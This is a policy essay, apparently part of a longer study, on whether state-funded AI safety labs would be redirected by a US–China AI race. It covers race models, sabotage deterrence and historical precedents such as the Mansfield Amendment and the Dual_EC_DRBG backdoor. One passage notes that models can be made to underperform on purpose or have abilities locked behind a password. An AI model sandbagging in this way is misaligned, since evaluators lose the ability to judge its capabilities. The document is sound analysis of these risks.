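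Governments have funded CERN and the Human Genome Project at hundreds of millions of dollars a year without an enemy in view. They spent at the level of the Manhattan Project and Apollo when they had a rival to beat. A safety laboratory that studies other organizations' models could operate on a budget like CERN's, so it would have little need to name a rival. A safety laboratory that trains its own frontier models would need funding closer to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, and its founders would probably have to name a rival to get it.

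## Why a race between states could put speed ahead of safety

A government that funds a frontier laboratory to beat a rival has a reason to object whenever the staff ask for more time. According to the second premise of the redirection argument, those objections prevail over safety work while a rival seems close. This cannot be true of every race, since a country ten years ahead could test its models for as long as it liked. The premise depends on how close a rival has to be before precautions weaken, and on what else weakens them.

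### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. A weaker team can therefore beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.

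Once a team wins, only its own precautions matter. If it chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The losers get 1 − e from a rival's working AI, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning. A rival's success is as good for them as their own when e = 0, and as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

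Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. The lead is the difference between their capabilities. Once the leader has chosen its safety s, the team behind can do one of two things:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the laggard then gets 1 − e, so it expects s × (1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader. To make up the lead, it has to choose a safety level just below s − lead. It then wins, and it expects a payoff equal to its own safety level, just under s − lead.

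If s is the leader's safety level and e is the enmity between the states, the trailing state gains by undercutting the leader when s − lead is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s × e > lead. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if s is no higher than lead / e. It wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = lead / e, or s = 1 if the lead is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for teams that know one another's capabilities.

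| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the first row, if the leader took every precaution, the laggard could win with safety just under 0.8, which is better than the 0.6 it would get by letting the leader win. So the laggard cuts its precautions, the leader responds by cutting its own, and both continue until the leader's safety falls to 0.5, a 50% risk that neither team wanted. At that point the laggard expects 0.3 whether it wins or lets the leader win, so it gains nothing by cutting further.

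Nobody has measured enmity between states, so the percentages are not forecasts, but the ratio of lead to enmity carries over to real cases. A government that presents AI as a struggle with an enemy raises enmity, and doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8 halves the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.25. Pooling the country's laboratories may lengthen the lead, but the lead would have to double to bring safety back to 0.5. If pooling lengthened it by only half, from 0.2 to 0.3, safety would be 0.375, still below its original level.

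Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same level of enmity, but only the laggard's enmity appears in their derivation. The leader cuts precautions because of how much the laggard minds losing, regardless of how much the leader would mind. If China is behind and the United States announces a bid for dominance, losing looks worse to the Chinese government, and the American laboratory has to take more risks to stay ahead.

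Under the formula, the second premise holds only when the lead is smaller than the enmity. With a larger lead, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

### Rivals, information and merged teams

The leading team's advantage tends to be smaller when more teams compete. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum that represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If the maximum is 1, enmity is 1 and the teams know one another's capabilities, the average chance of disaster is two in three with two teams and five in six with five. They therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge.

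"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that risk can rise when teams have more information. In one example, the maximum capability is 2, so that skill counts for more, and two teams have an enmity of 1. If neither team knows either team's capability, both take every precaution and the risk is zero. The average risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows its rival is right behind it has a definite reason to cut corners, whereas a team without any of this information would be taking a certain risk for an uncertain gain.

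Ignorance helps only if teams reason this way, and governments may not. Kuiken, the commissioner behind the 2024 recommendation, advised his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time. In the model, that amounts to treating the lead as close to zero, and a leader that believes its lead is zero takes no precautions.

### What the race model leaves out

In the model, more safety always means less speed, at a fixed rate. Real safety work varies a great deal. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers grew largely out of alignment research, and it made the chatbots more useful to customers. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, readers pointed out that AI systems may need some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all. One reader also suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

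If researchers found a way to halve how much each precaution slows a project, and both teams used it, the same algebra would give twice the safety. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 could reach a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.25, the same gain as from doubling its lead. Even a government that only wanted to win would therefore have a reason to fund this research. It would have much less reason to fund safety work that only slows a project down, such as months of testing before release, so safety funding could continue while the slow kinds of safety work disappeared.

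Every team in the model also knows how dangerous its choices are. But in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction until there is concrete evidence of it. An official who thinks the danger is imaginary would cut precautions however large or small the country's lead. Rendall and colleagues add that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone.

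In the model, the race also happens in a single step, although a real leader could hurry early and slow down later. The laggard can only cut its own precautions. It cannot steal the leader's work, damage the leader's data centres or propose a treaty, and much of the argument since 2013 has been about those options.

### Attack, restraint and sabotage

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. The paper accepts both assumptions. A rival that expects to end up at another state's mercy then has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds, for example by hacking it or striking its data centres. It would hold back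 only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had progressed, or thought it could win the race itself. But if the rival does not understand the stakes, there is no need to race it, and a project on that scale would be hard to hide. That leaves the case where the rival thinks it can win, in a race so close that the leader has no spare time for safety.

If Rendall and colleagues are right, a lead long enough to allow time for alignment work is also long enough to provoke an attack. Their argument assumes that the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage, an assumption they adopt only to criticise it. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. A state that could still deter the winner would find second place easier to accept, and would have less reason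 to attack or to race.

Katzke and Futerman also dispute that states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. (The table they print fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first, the reverse of the usual order.)

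These numbers make cooperation look easy. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better when p is above 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 1/2. Their case for cooperation therefore depends on governments seeing a race as extremely dangerous, and many officials who call for a race deny that it is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue, from a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

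Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational state races despite the risk of losing control. American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so building is the smaller risk. If inspections cut the 20% to 5%, holding back would be better. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work, because a superintelligence project would look quite different from ordinary civilian AI. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

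In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data. They compare the attitude behind an AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and think officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. In the race model, that attitude corresponds to an enmity close to 1.

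Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. So a wartime project did set a strict limit and keep to it. But the check took only some physicists' time, gave a clear answer and did not delay the bomb. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation for the chance of losing control of an AI system. Finding out more could take months, and a government in a race would not want to wait.

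Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter one another with the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to build AI capable of dominating the others would expect them to disrupt its project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. For the same reason they oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, which satellites could easily find and China would try to stop. A government frontier laboratory would face the same threat even if its founders wanted only safety, because its rivals could not be sure of that.

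A state that is behind can stay in the race by threatening sabotage, without cutting its own precautions. If the threat worked, every state would slow down. But it works only when states can see what their rivals are doing, and teams in the race model were less careful when they could see more. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the standoff would be stable only while projects stayed visible and easy to damage, and that both conditions are hard to predict. It rates the risk of losing control as lower under threats of sabotage than under an American national project, but the risk of war as high under both.

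### One project instead of several

A government could try to lengthen its lead by merging its country's AI companies into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this idea. In its account, putting all the chips in one place should speed up American development, which could paradoxically reduce racing, because a country further ahead has more room to slow down later.

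Forethought, a research organisation, then lists reasons why it might not. China might respond by centralising too, and might do it more efficiently. It might also try harder to steal the project's models, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. The merged project could be slow and bureaucratic, and fewer teams would produce fewer new ideas. If the government justified the merger by the need to beat China, it would also find it politically harder to pause when a pause mattered most, even with a longer lead.

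The political effect is the one relevant to a safety laboratory. In the race model, the leader always takes as many safety precautions as its lead allows, so the length of the lead determines the amount of safety. In Forethought's account, the way a government obtains its lead also affects how willing it is to use that lead for safety. A laboratory that got its budget by promising to win the race would have to justify any pause to the same ministers.

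Forethought also thinks competition between companies has some benefits. Companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and compete to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. A single project would remove these pressures along with the harmful ones. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, and it expects centralising to make racing with China worse. It calls this judgment very uncertain.

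*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is more optimistic about one part of the idea but more pessimistic overall. In its account, a project that absorbed other developers could extend its lead and gain "breathing room", and its leaders could use it to enforce a halt if they decided the work was too dangerous. But it also lists ways an American national project could fail, including one where alignment turns out to be easy and humanity fails anyway because the work was rushed. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI and so was unlikely to favour a national project. Still, the second premise predicts this failure, and no technical discovery would prevent it.

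An international project, in which several governments build AGI together, might avoid some of this. It would remove the rivalry from the race model only if the rival were one of those governments. Forethought returned to the idea of an international project in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of papers it describes as work in progress and does not plan to take much further.

### Whether a lead buys safety

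When Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, took charge of the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, he argued that not being first increases the risks, particularly those from adversaries. "Being first will better enable us to address those risks," he said, according to Townhall (2026), a conservative news site.

There are good arguments for Aschenbrenner's view. Once someone has won the race, only the winner's precautions matter. If the United States would be more careful than China, an American victory is safer, and safety research by an American laboratory that fell behind would help only if the winner used it. A leader also encounters new dangers first and may have time to prepare defences before others can exploit them. He added that a leader could negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

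The race model also supports Clayton, since a longer lead means more safety. But the teams in the model, by design, care only about winning and avoiding disaster, and they use their whole lead for precautions. The safety gained from a lead also depends on enmity. An extra 0.1 of lead adds 0.25 of safety when enmity is 0.4, but half as much when enmity is 0.8. Clayton's force has the task of keeping America in the lead, and if it does this in a way that frightens China, each month it gains will add less safety.

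Real governments can also use a lead to build weapons or get further ahead. The United States has loosened its export controls several times, including by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see these changes as a sign that the United States is not consistently racing. In making them, the government also gave away part of its lead for the sake of trade.

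The closest historical test is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would have given up its bombs only once inspections were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the talks failed. The United States made a serious offer despite its monopoly, but on terms that kept its lead to the end. It also did not pause its own programme during the talks, and exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946.

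Rendall and colleagues find further gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence before China launched a preventive attack, and then either frighten China into accepting American terms or overthrow its government without intolerable losses. Giving one country that much power might also lead to a dictatorship there. Finally, American leaders would have to want the safety agreement, and Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration talks of global AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

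Clayton may still be right that coming second is worse than coming first, but a person could agree about which country should win while doubting that the winner would slow down. That doubt matters more to a safety laboratory, because a longer lead gives it no more time for its work if its funder would never give up speed for safety.

### Whether the United States and China are racing

American leaders often talk about an AI race. President Trump said in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins, and his administration has argued against regulation by warning that the US could fall behind competitors. The chip sales, however, are evidence against such a race.

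Rendall and colleagues think it "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing. They do not see the secrecy and strict technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China is racing for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. They say much of the lobbying behind this claim comes from the technology industry, which would gain from a policy of racing.

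Their evidence that China is not racing is mostly other people's analysis of public statements and policy, and public behaviour cannot rule out a secret programme. Two of the three had already written a paper called "Against racing to AGI". They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. But their view fits what the Commission's staff wrote in 2026 about China's strength in factories and open models, and nobody who claims that China is racing has published comparable evidence.

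The second premise does not require a real race, only that funders believe a rival is close. That makes a mistaken belief more harmful. If China is not trying to win, it has little reason to cut safety to get ahead, and an American laboratory could take its precautions without losing anything.

Governments also have trouble telling how close a rival is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that developers can deliberately make a model underperform or lock its abilities behind a password, and that tests cannot show the full extent of a model's abilities. In the race model, a leader with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.4 can take every precaution. If its officials believe the lead is only 0.2, they will take half of them and accept a 50% chance of disaster that a better estimate would have avoided.

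## How governments have redirected public research before

Past cases offer a test of the third premise of the redirection argument because they show how governments have used their power over the research they fund, and how much of the original work survived. The best-documented cases are in physics, computing, nuclear reactors and encryption, though they are only analogies to AI. Governments used different means in these cases, and a laboratory's founders can guard against some of them more easily than others.

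### A rule about military relevance

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense funded much university science with no obvious military use. Its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) became the main funder of AI after it opened a computing office in 1962. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, the field's pioneers did not have to worry about immediate applications for the first ten to fifteen years of ARPA funding.

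In November 1969 Congress passed Public Law 91-121, and section 203 of the law barred the Pentagon from funding any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield, the Democratic Senate majority leader.

Mansfield wanted to reduce the military's influence over universities. Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* reported in February 1970 that he objected to the Pentagon requesting $311 million for the kind of basic research universities do, more than the $277 million of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency for basic science. He suggested cutting the Pentagon's figure to a quarter of the NSF's by mid-1971, a reduction of about $240 million on those numbers. He left the president and Congress to decide whether the NSF should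 take over the projects, and said that a smaller total would not be a national calamity.

The Pentagon first replied that its research was already relevant and that it expected no new kind of review. After Mansfield protested, the deputy defence secretary ordered project managers to explain in writing how each project served a military function, and to end any that did not.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the act's results in *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research* (1970). The armed services had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. The disqualified projects with 1970 funding accounted for $8.8 million of the $379 million available, or about 2%. The Navy gave up a 14-year study of preventing tooth decay. The Air Force dropped work on a better rabies vaccine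 and a study of whistling swans that might have reduced collisions with aircraft.

Whether a project passed depended heavily on who judged it. Army headquarters reinstated half of the 28 current projects that a field office had disqualified. In one Navy physics programme, the first reviewers rejected five projects, but their superiors rejected 47. Officials told the auditors that the right phrases could make nearly any project look relevant.

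ARPA kept all 403 of its projects. Its director told Congress that he and his deputy had begun steering the agency toward military work in late 1967 and early 1968, well before the amendment. He said the amendment reinforced that choice and required them to record each project's military purpose.

The amendment still affected AI research, and the National Research Council calls it the most important outside influence on ARPA's shift toward applied work. ARPA's funding for the leading university groups hardly fell, but its managers wanted more interim reports and tangible results. A critical British review of AI in 1973 added to the pressure, and the agency moved money out of robotics and toward research with a defined mission.

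A speech recognition project shows how the measure of success had changed. ARPA spent $3 million a year on it for five years from 1971, intending to fund a second five-year phase. A resulting system built at Carnegie Mellon University came close to the original targets and may have exceeded them, but the agency dropped the second phase after a dispute over the tests. J.C.R. Licklider, the computing office's first director, later said that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced a conspicuous device. IBM continued its own work on speech, and two former Carnegie Mellon students later founded Dragon Systems, whose dictation software grew out of the project.

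Accounts differ on how much the field as a whole suffered. The AI researcher Nilsson (2013) argues in *Boomtimes* that the amendment hurt basic research in the 1970s but that the promise of applications sustained overall funding. His example in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2009) is the Information Sciences Institute in California, founded in 1972 specifically to pursue applications. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), noting that the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. He accepts that the few elite laboratories that depended on ARPA may have had a harder time.

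Within a year, Congress softened the Mansfield Amendment's wording so that a project needed only a "potential" relationship to a military function in the opinion of the defence secretary. ARPA kept demanding military justification even after the strict rule ended. Mansfield had tried to keep the military out of university science, but his amendment gave ARPA's managers another reason to make the research they kept funding more military. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, an article in the magazine Science for the People, which criticised military research, argued that this had some benefit because, for a time, military work either left the universities or became easier to recognise there.

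A safety laboratory's charter could create the same problem. If it required every project to show "a direct relationship to AI safety", the funder's officials would decide what counted, and staff would soon learn which descriptions of their work those officials accepted.

### A new programme beside the old one

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason. American computer scientists and officials warned that their country might lose its lead. In 1983 DARPA responded with the $1 billion Strategic Computing Initiative, which Levin and Maas judged premature. According to the official summary of *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan DARPA sent to Congress, the goal was to give the United States a broad range of machine intelligence technology and demonstrate its applications.

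Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, mainly wanted to build general technology that many projects could use. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, wanted applications that would win support from Congress and the armed services, and the programme ended up including both. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the engineer who helped outline the applications looked for ones that Kahn's technology could support and that would interest the services. He and his colleagues chose an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, a driverless vehicle for the Army and a system to help the Navy manage battles around its aircraft carriers. The plan, quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, envisaged "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could scout and attack.

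The effect on AI research is visible in budget figures that the National Research Council reproduces.

| Federal money for AI research | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research, all agencies | $44.1m | $86m |
| Applied research, all agencies | $61.5m | $188m |
| Strategic Computing, counted as applied | $49m | $115m |
| Applied share of the total | 58% | 69% |
| DARPA's basic research | $21.6m | $36m |
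| DARPA's applied research | $56m | $151m |

Funding for basic AI research nearly doubled in four years but shrank as a share of the total. At DARPA, it fell from 28% of the AI budget to 19%. The council warns that such categories are somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence, but its other evidence agrees with the figures. About 60% of the new programme's money went to industry, and most of the main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms.

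DARPA's Strategic Computing programme did not need to cancel anyone's grant to change what the AI field worked on, because it offered new money for different work, and students and contractors followed the money. A scientist who had been short of money in the 1970s could reasonably have seen the programme as a rescue. *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), the standard history, has a section on the driverless vehicle called "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". The contractors had to hold regular public trials, and preparing for each one took time from the research needed for the next.

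They struggled to meet the programme's milestones, partly because the AI was less capable than the plan had assumed. By the end of the decade, the emphasis in advanced computing had moved to other problems, such as weather modelling. Speech recognition and university work on driverless vehicles benefited from the programme and continued after it ended.

Strategic Computing had military goals from the start, so it did not drift, but it changed the balance of the field around it. It also reflects poorly on the judgement behind it, because it was partly a response to Japan's Fifth Generation, a civilian industrial project that ended in 1992 without overtaking American computing.

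### One official for both reactors and their safety

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the Manhattan Project in 1947, and by the mid-1950s it both promoted nuclear power and licensed commercial reactors. From late 1964 Milton Shaw headed its division for reactor development. Shaw had worked for Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the Navy's nuclear fleet. Shaw's main interest was the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, but his division also controlled the money for safety research.

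The hardest safety question was what would happen if a large reactor lost its cooling water. The chain reaction would stop, but radioactive decay would keep heating the fuel and could melt it within minutes. Companies relied on emergency systems to flood the core with fresh water, and nobody had tested those systems at near full scale.

In 1963 engineers at the Atomic Energy Commission's test station in Idaho started a $19.4 million project called the Loss-of-Fluid Test. They planned to build a small reactor, break its coolant pipe and measure what happened, probably in the winter of 1968. According to *The Shaw Effect*, a chapter of Idaho National Laboratory's official history, Milton Shaw, the commission's director of reactor development, stopped the work when it was about a tenth complete because he distrusted the quality of the parts. The project then stalled while officials in Washington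 argued over whether to study core melts at all. The officials held back money that Congress had already appropriated, and the station laid off staff.

Some people in Idaho thought that Shaw was taking LOFT's money for the breeder, though the history includes no financial records that prove it. Shaw also believed that good engineering and reliable backup systems would prevent a meltdown, so studying one moment by moment was a waste of money. Some AEC staff doubted that a small reactor could reveal much about large ones. Shaw did not oppose safety, but he decided which safety research was worth doing, and his job was to get reactors built. The regulators needed LOFT's results to judge licence applications, and they had no research budget of their own.

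In late 1970, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor. Escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the same break that had drained the original coolant. The computer programs used to design real reactors had not predicted this. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a 1974 account by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, reports that AEC officials asked Congress for more money for safety research in May 1971, then cancelled experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in June. In those experiments, fuel rods were swelling and rupturing at temperatures well below those the AEC was about to allow. William Cottrell, who directed Oak Ridge's nuclear safety research, protested that he was astounded, because nobody knew what a core would do in such an accident.

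On 29 June the commissioners adopted interim safety criteria that every reactor then running or awaiting a licence could meet. Stricter criteria might have forced companies to run their plants at lower power or rebuild parts of them. Earlier that month President Nixon had made building a demonstration breeder reactor a national goal for 1980.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the criteria. Its members visited Oak Ridge that November and were surprised that the AEC's own experts shared most of their doubts. Some of those experts repeated these doubts publicly at the AEC's hearings, which ran, with breaks, from January 1972 to July 1973. In December 1973 the commissioners issued stricter criteria, lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

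Alvin Weinberg, who had run Oak Ridge since 1955, lost his job during the dispute. Nuclear Green (2010), a partisan blog by a childhood friend of Weinberg's son, dates the firing to 1972 and blames a clique around Congressman Chet Holifield that included Shaw and Rickover. Weinberg's own memoir also says that Holifield told him to leave nuclear energy if he was so worried about safety. Weinberg also favoured a different reactor design from Shaw's, so the case was not purely about safety. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, Shaw barely consulted the laboratories' senior staff before ending their work on alternatives. The laboratories' safety research shrank at the same time and later stopped, because officials thought it unnecessary or were content to leave it to industry. The Navy's good record with reactors had encouraged these officials to think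 that they had already solved the problem.

In May 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and he resigned soon afterwards. In October 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. It gave the development of nuclear power to one new agency and licensing to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which got its own research office. LOFT ran its first test with a working nuclear core in December 1978, about ten years late. Less than four months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and partly melted.

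Shaw could influence safety research without any change in the AEC's founding law because he had the authority to decide when to spend money and on what. He was pursuing cheap electricity, not an advantage over a military rival, so the AEC case is evidence about how a funder redirects research but not about the motive that the redirection argument assumes. It is also evidence that a government can undo the damage, though doing so took a failed test, a group of stubborn outsiders, two years of hearings and an act of Congress.

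### Reliance on a security agency

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US institute for testing AI, writes the encryption standards that civilian agencies must follow and many companies adopt. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and employs far more cryptographers than NIST. US law requires NIST to consult the NSA on these standards.

In 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating random numbers, which encryption needs for its keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. At each step it multiplied P by a secret number to get the next secret number, then multiplied Q by that new number to produce an output that anyone might see.

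Anyone who knew a number d such that P equals d times Q could predict the generator's output. From one block of output, they could try about 65,000 possibilities for the few bits the method discards and recover the point s times Q, where s is the secret number. Multiplying that point by d gives s times P, which contains the next secret number, and from that they could predict everything the generator produced afterward. Anyone who chose Q freely and derived P from it would know d, and nobody else could practically work it out.

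Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in August 2007, taking care not to accuse anyone. The method was also much slower than the other three, so there was little honest reason to use it. In 2004, a NIST cryptographer had asked where Q came from, and one of the draft's authors replied that the NSA had ruled out generating it openly. NIST kept the method in the standard.

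In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme costing about $250 million a year to influence the design of commercial products. The *New York Times* reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

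NIST told users to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG within days of the newspaper reports, and removed it from the final standard in 2015. It also asked a panel of outside experts to examine how the method had become part of the standard. The panel concluded in 2014 that NIST had deferred to the NSA when it should have used its own judgement, and recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and feel free to reject the NSA's advice. The other three methods remained in use, and NIST still writes the standards.

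The NSA could influence the NIST standard because it knew more than NIST's staff did. Congress, which funds NIST, did not order this. NIST's mission and budget stayed the same, and the standard was public. The episode concerned one method among many, so it does not show a lasting drift of the whole institution. But it is a warning for any safety institute that relies on intelligence agencies for its knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, because the institute's staff may be unable to tell when the advice serves another purpose.

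### Whether there was a course to bend

A critic can object that these comparisons assume too much, because the claim that military money diverted research depends on some idea of where the research would otherwise have gone. Historians of American physics have argued about this since 1987, when Paul Forman published "Behind Quantum Electronics", a study of the years from 1940 to 1960. He argued that money from the military and the AEC had drawn most American physicists into the pursuit of national security and had turned physics toward techniques and devices. In his account, physicists thought they were free because their sponsors rarely gave orders, but they had come to find the sponsors' problems interesting.

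In 1990, Daniel Kevles disputed the claim that military funding had diverted American physics from its true course. He argued that no such true course existed, because physics is what physicists do, and patrons and circumstances had always shaped their work. American physicists also helped write the Cold War research agenda by sitting on the committees that advised the armed services.

Forman's argument depends on the content of research, so it gains support if the fields that grew fastest were those the armed services needed, and if physicists came to prize skills that suited weapons and radar. Someone who accepts Kevles's reply would say this shows only that physics and the military developed together. They would want evidence that physicists gave up problems they themselves thought more important, or a defensible account of what physicists would have done with other money.

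The maser, the forerunner of the laser, fits either Forman's account or Kevles's. Charles Townes had the idea in 1951 while in Washington for a meeting of a Navy committee on generating very short radio waves. The Navy wanted these waves for radar and communications, which fits Forman's account. Townes, who chaired the committee, wanted to use them to study molecules, which fits Kevles's.

A similar disagreement has continued in the history of AI. Haigh describes Paul Edwards' argument that ARPA's influence drew early AI into a military dream of enclosing the country in a protective bubble of technology. Haigh is inclined to see the field's founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who spent a little Cold War money on their own obsessions. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), Widder, Gururaja and Suchman take a position closer to Forman's and use his word, "enlistment". They studied Pentagon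 calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023, and argue that even calls for basic AI research draw scientists into military aims. Pentagon officials have sometimes agreed. In 1970 one told *Physics Today* that his department had no basic research if the term meant knowledge for its own sake.

Kevles's objection is strong for a whole science such as physics, which nobody founded and which has no written purpose. A laboratory does have a founding purpose, usually set out in a statute or charter, so its later work can fairly be compared with that. But the objection still applies to how research interests change within a laboratory. A defence ministry's questions about controlling autonomous weapons could gradually become what the laboratory's scientists consider the most interesting part of alignment, and the scientists would say they had chosen to work on those questions.

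### Safety engineers inside a weapons programme

Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A Sandia engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from detonating. After further accidents in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the Pentagon later that year set a limit of one in a million on the chance that a weapon would detonate in an accident.

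To meet the requirement, engineers at Sandia enclosed the parts that set off the weapon in a barrier that kept out stray electricity. Only a "strong link", a switch that responded to one unusual pattern of signals, would let the firing current through. Inside the barrier was a "weak link", a part the weapon needed to detonate. It was designed to fail early in a fire, so that heat would disable the weapon before it could damage the strong link.

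The first weapon with the full system entered service in 1977, but older weapons remained in use. Sandia had urged the government in 1974 to upgrade or retire the least safe of them, and Bob Peurifoy, the engineer who pressed the case hardest, continued to do so for about fifteen years. Upgrades cost money that the Air Force preferred to spend on new weapons, and some officers feared that extra safety devices would make a bomb less likely to work in war. In 1990 a panel of physicists advising Congress found that only about half the stockpile had the new system. That year the defence secretary removed one of the missile types that worried Sandia from bombers on alert.

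Of these cases, Sandia is the one where safety research did best inside a programme meant to outdo a rival. Nobody redirected the engineers, because an accidental nuclear explosion on American soil would have been a disaster for the weapons programme as well as for the public. Their employer wanted the research but was slow to pay for its use. A government racing for AGI might similarly support work on keeping its systems under control but not use the results because installing them would delay the next model. Unlike alignment researchers so far, Sandia's engineers also had a failure they could define precisely and test in a fire.

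### How often it happens

Historians and journalists write about these cases because something went wrong, so the cases are good evidence of how redirection happens but nearly worthless as evidence of how often it does. The third premise would have strong support if four projects out of ten were redirected, but weak support if it were four out of four hundred. A fair estimate would start with a list of public research programmes at their founding and follow all of them, including the uneventful ones.

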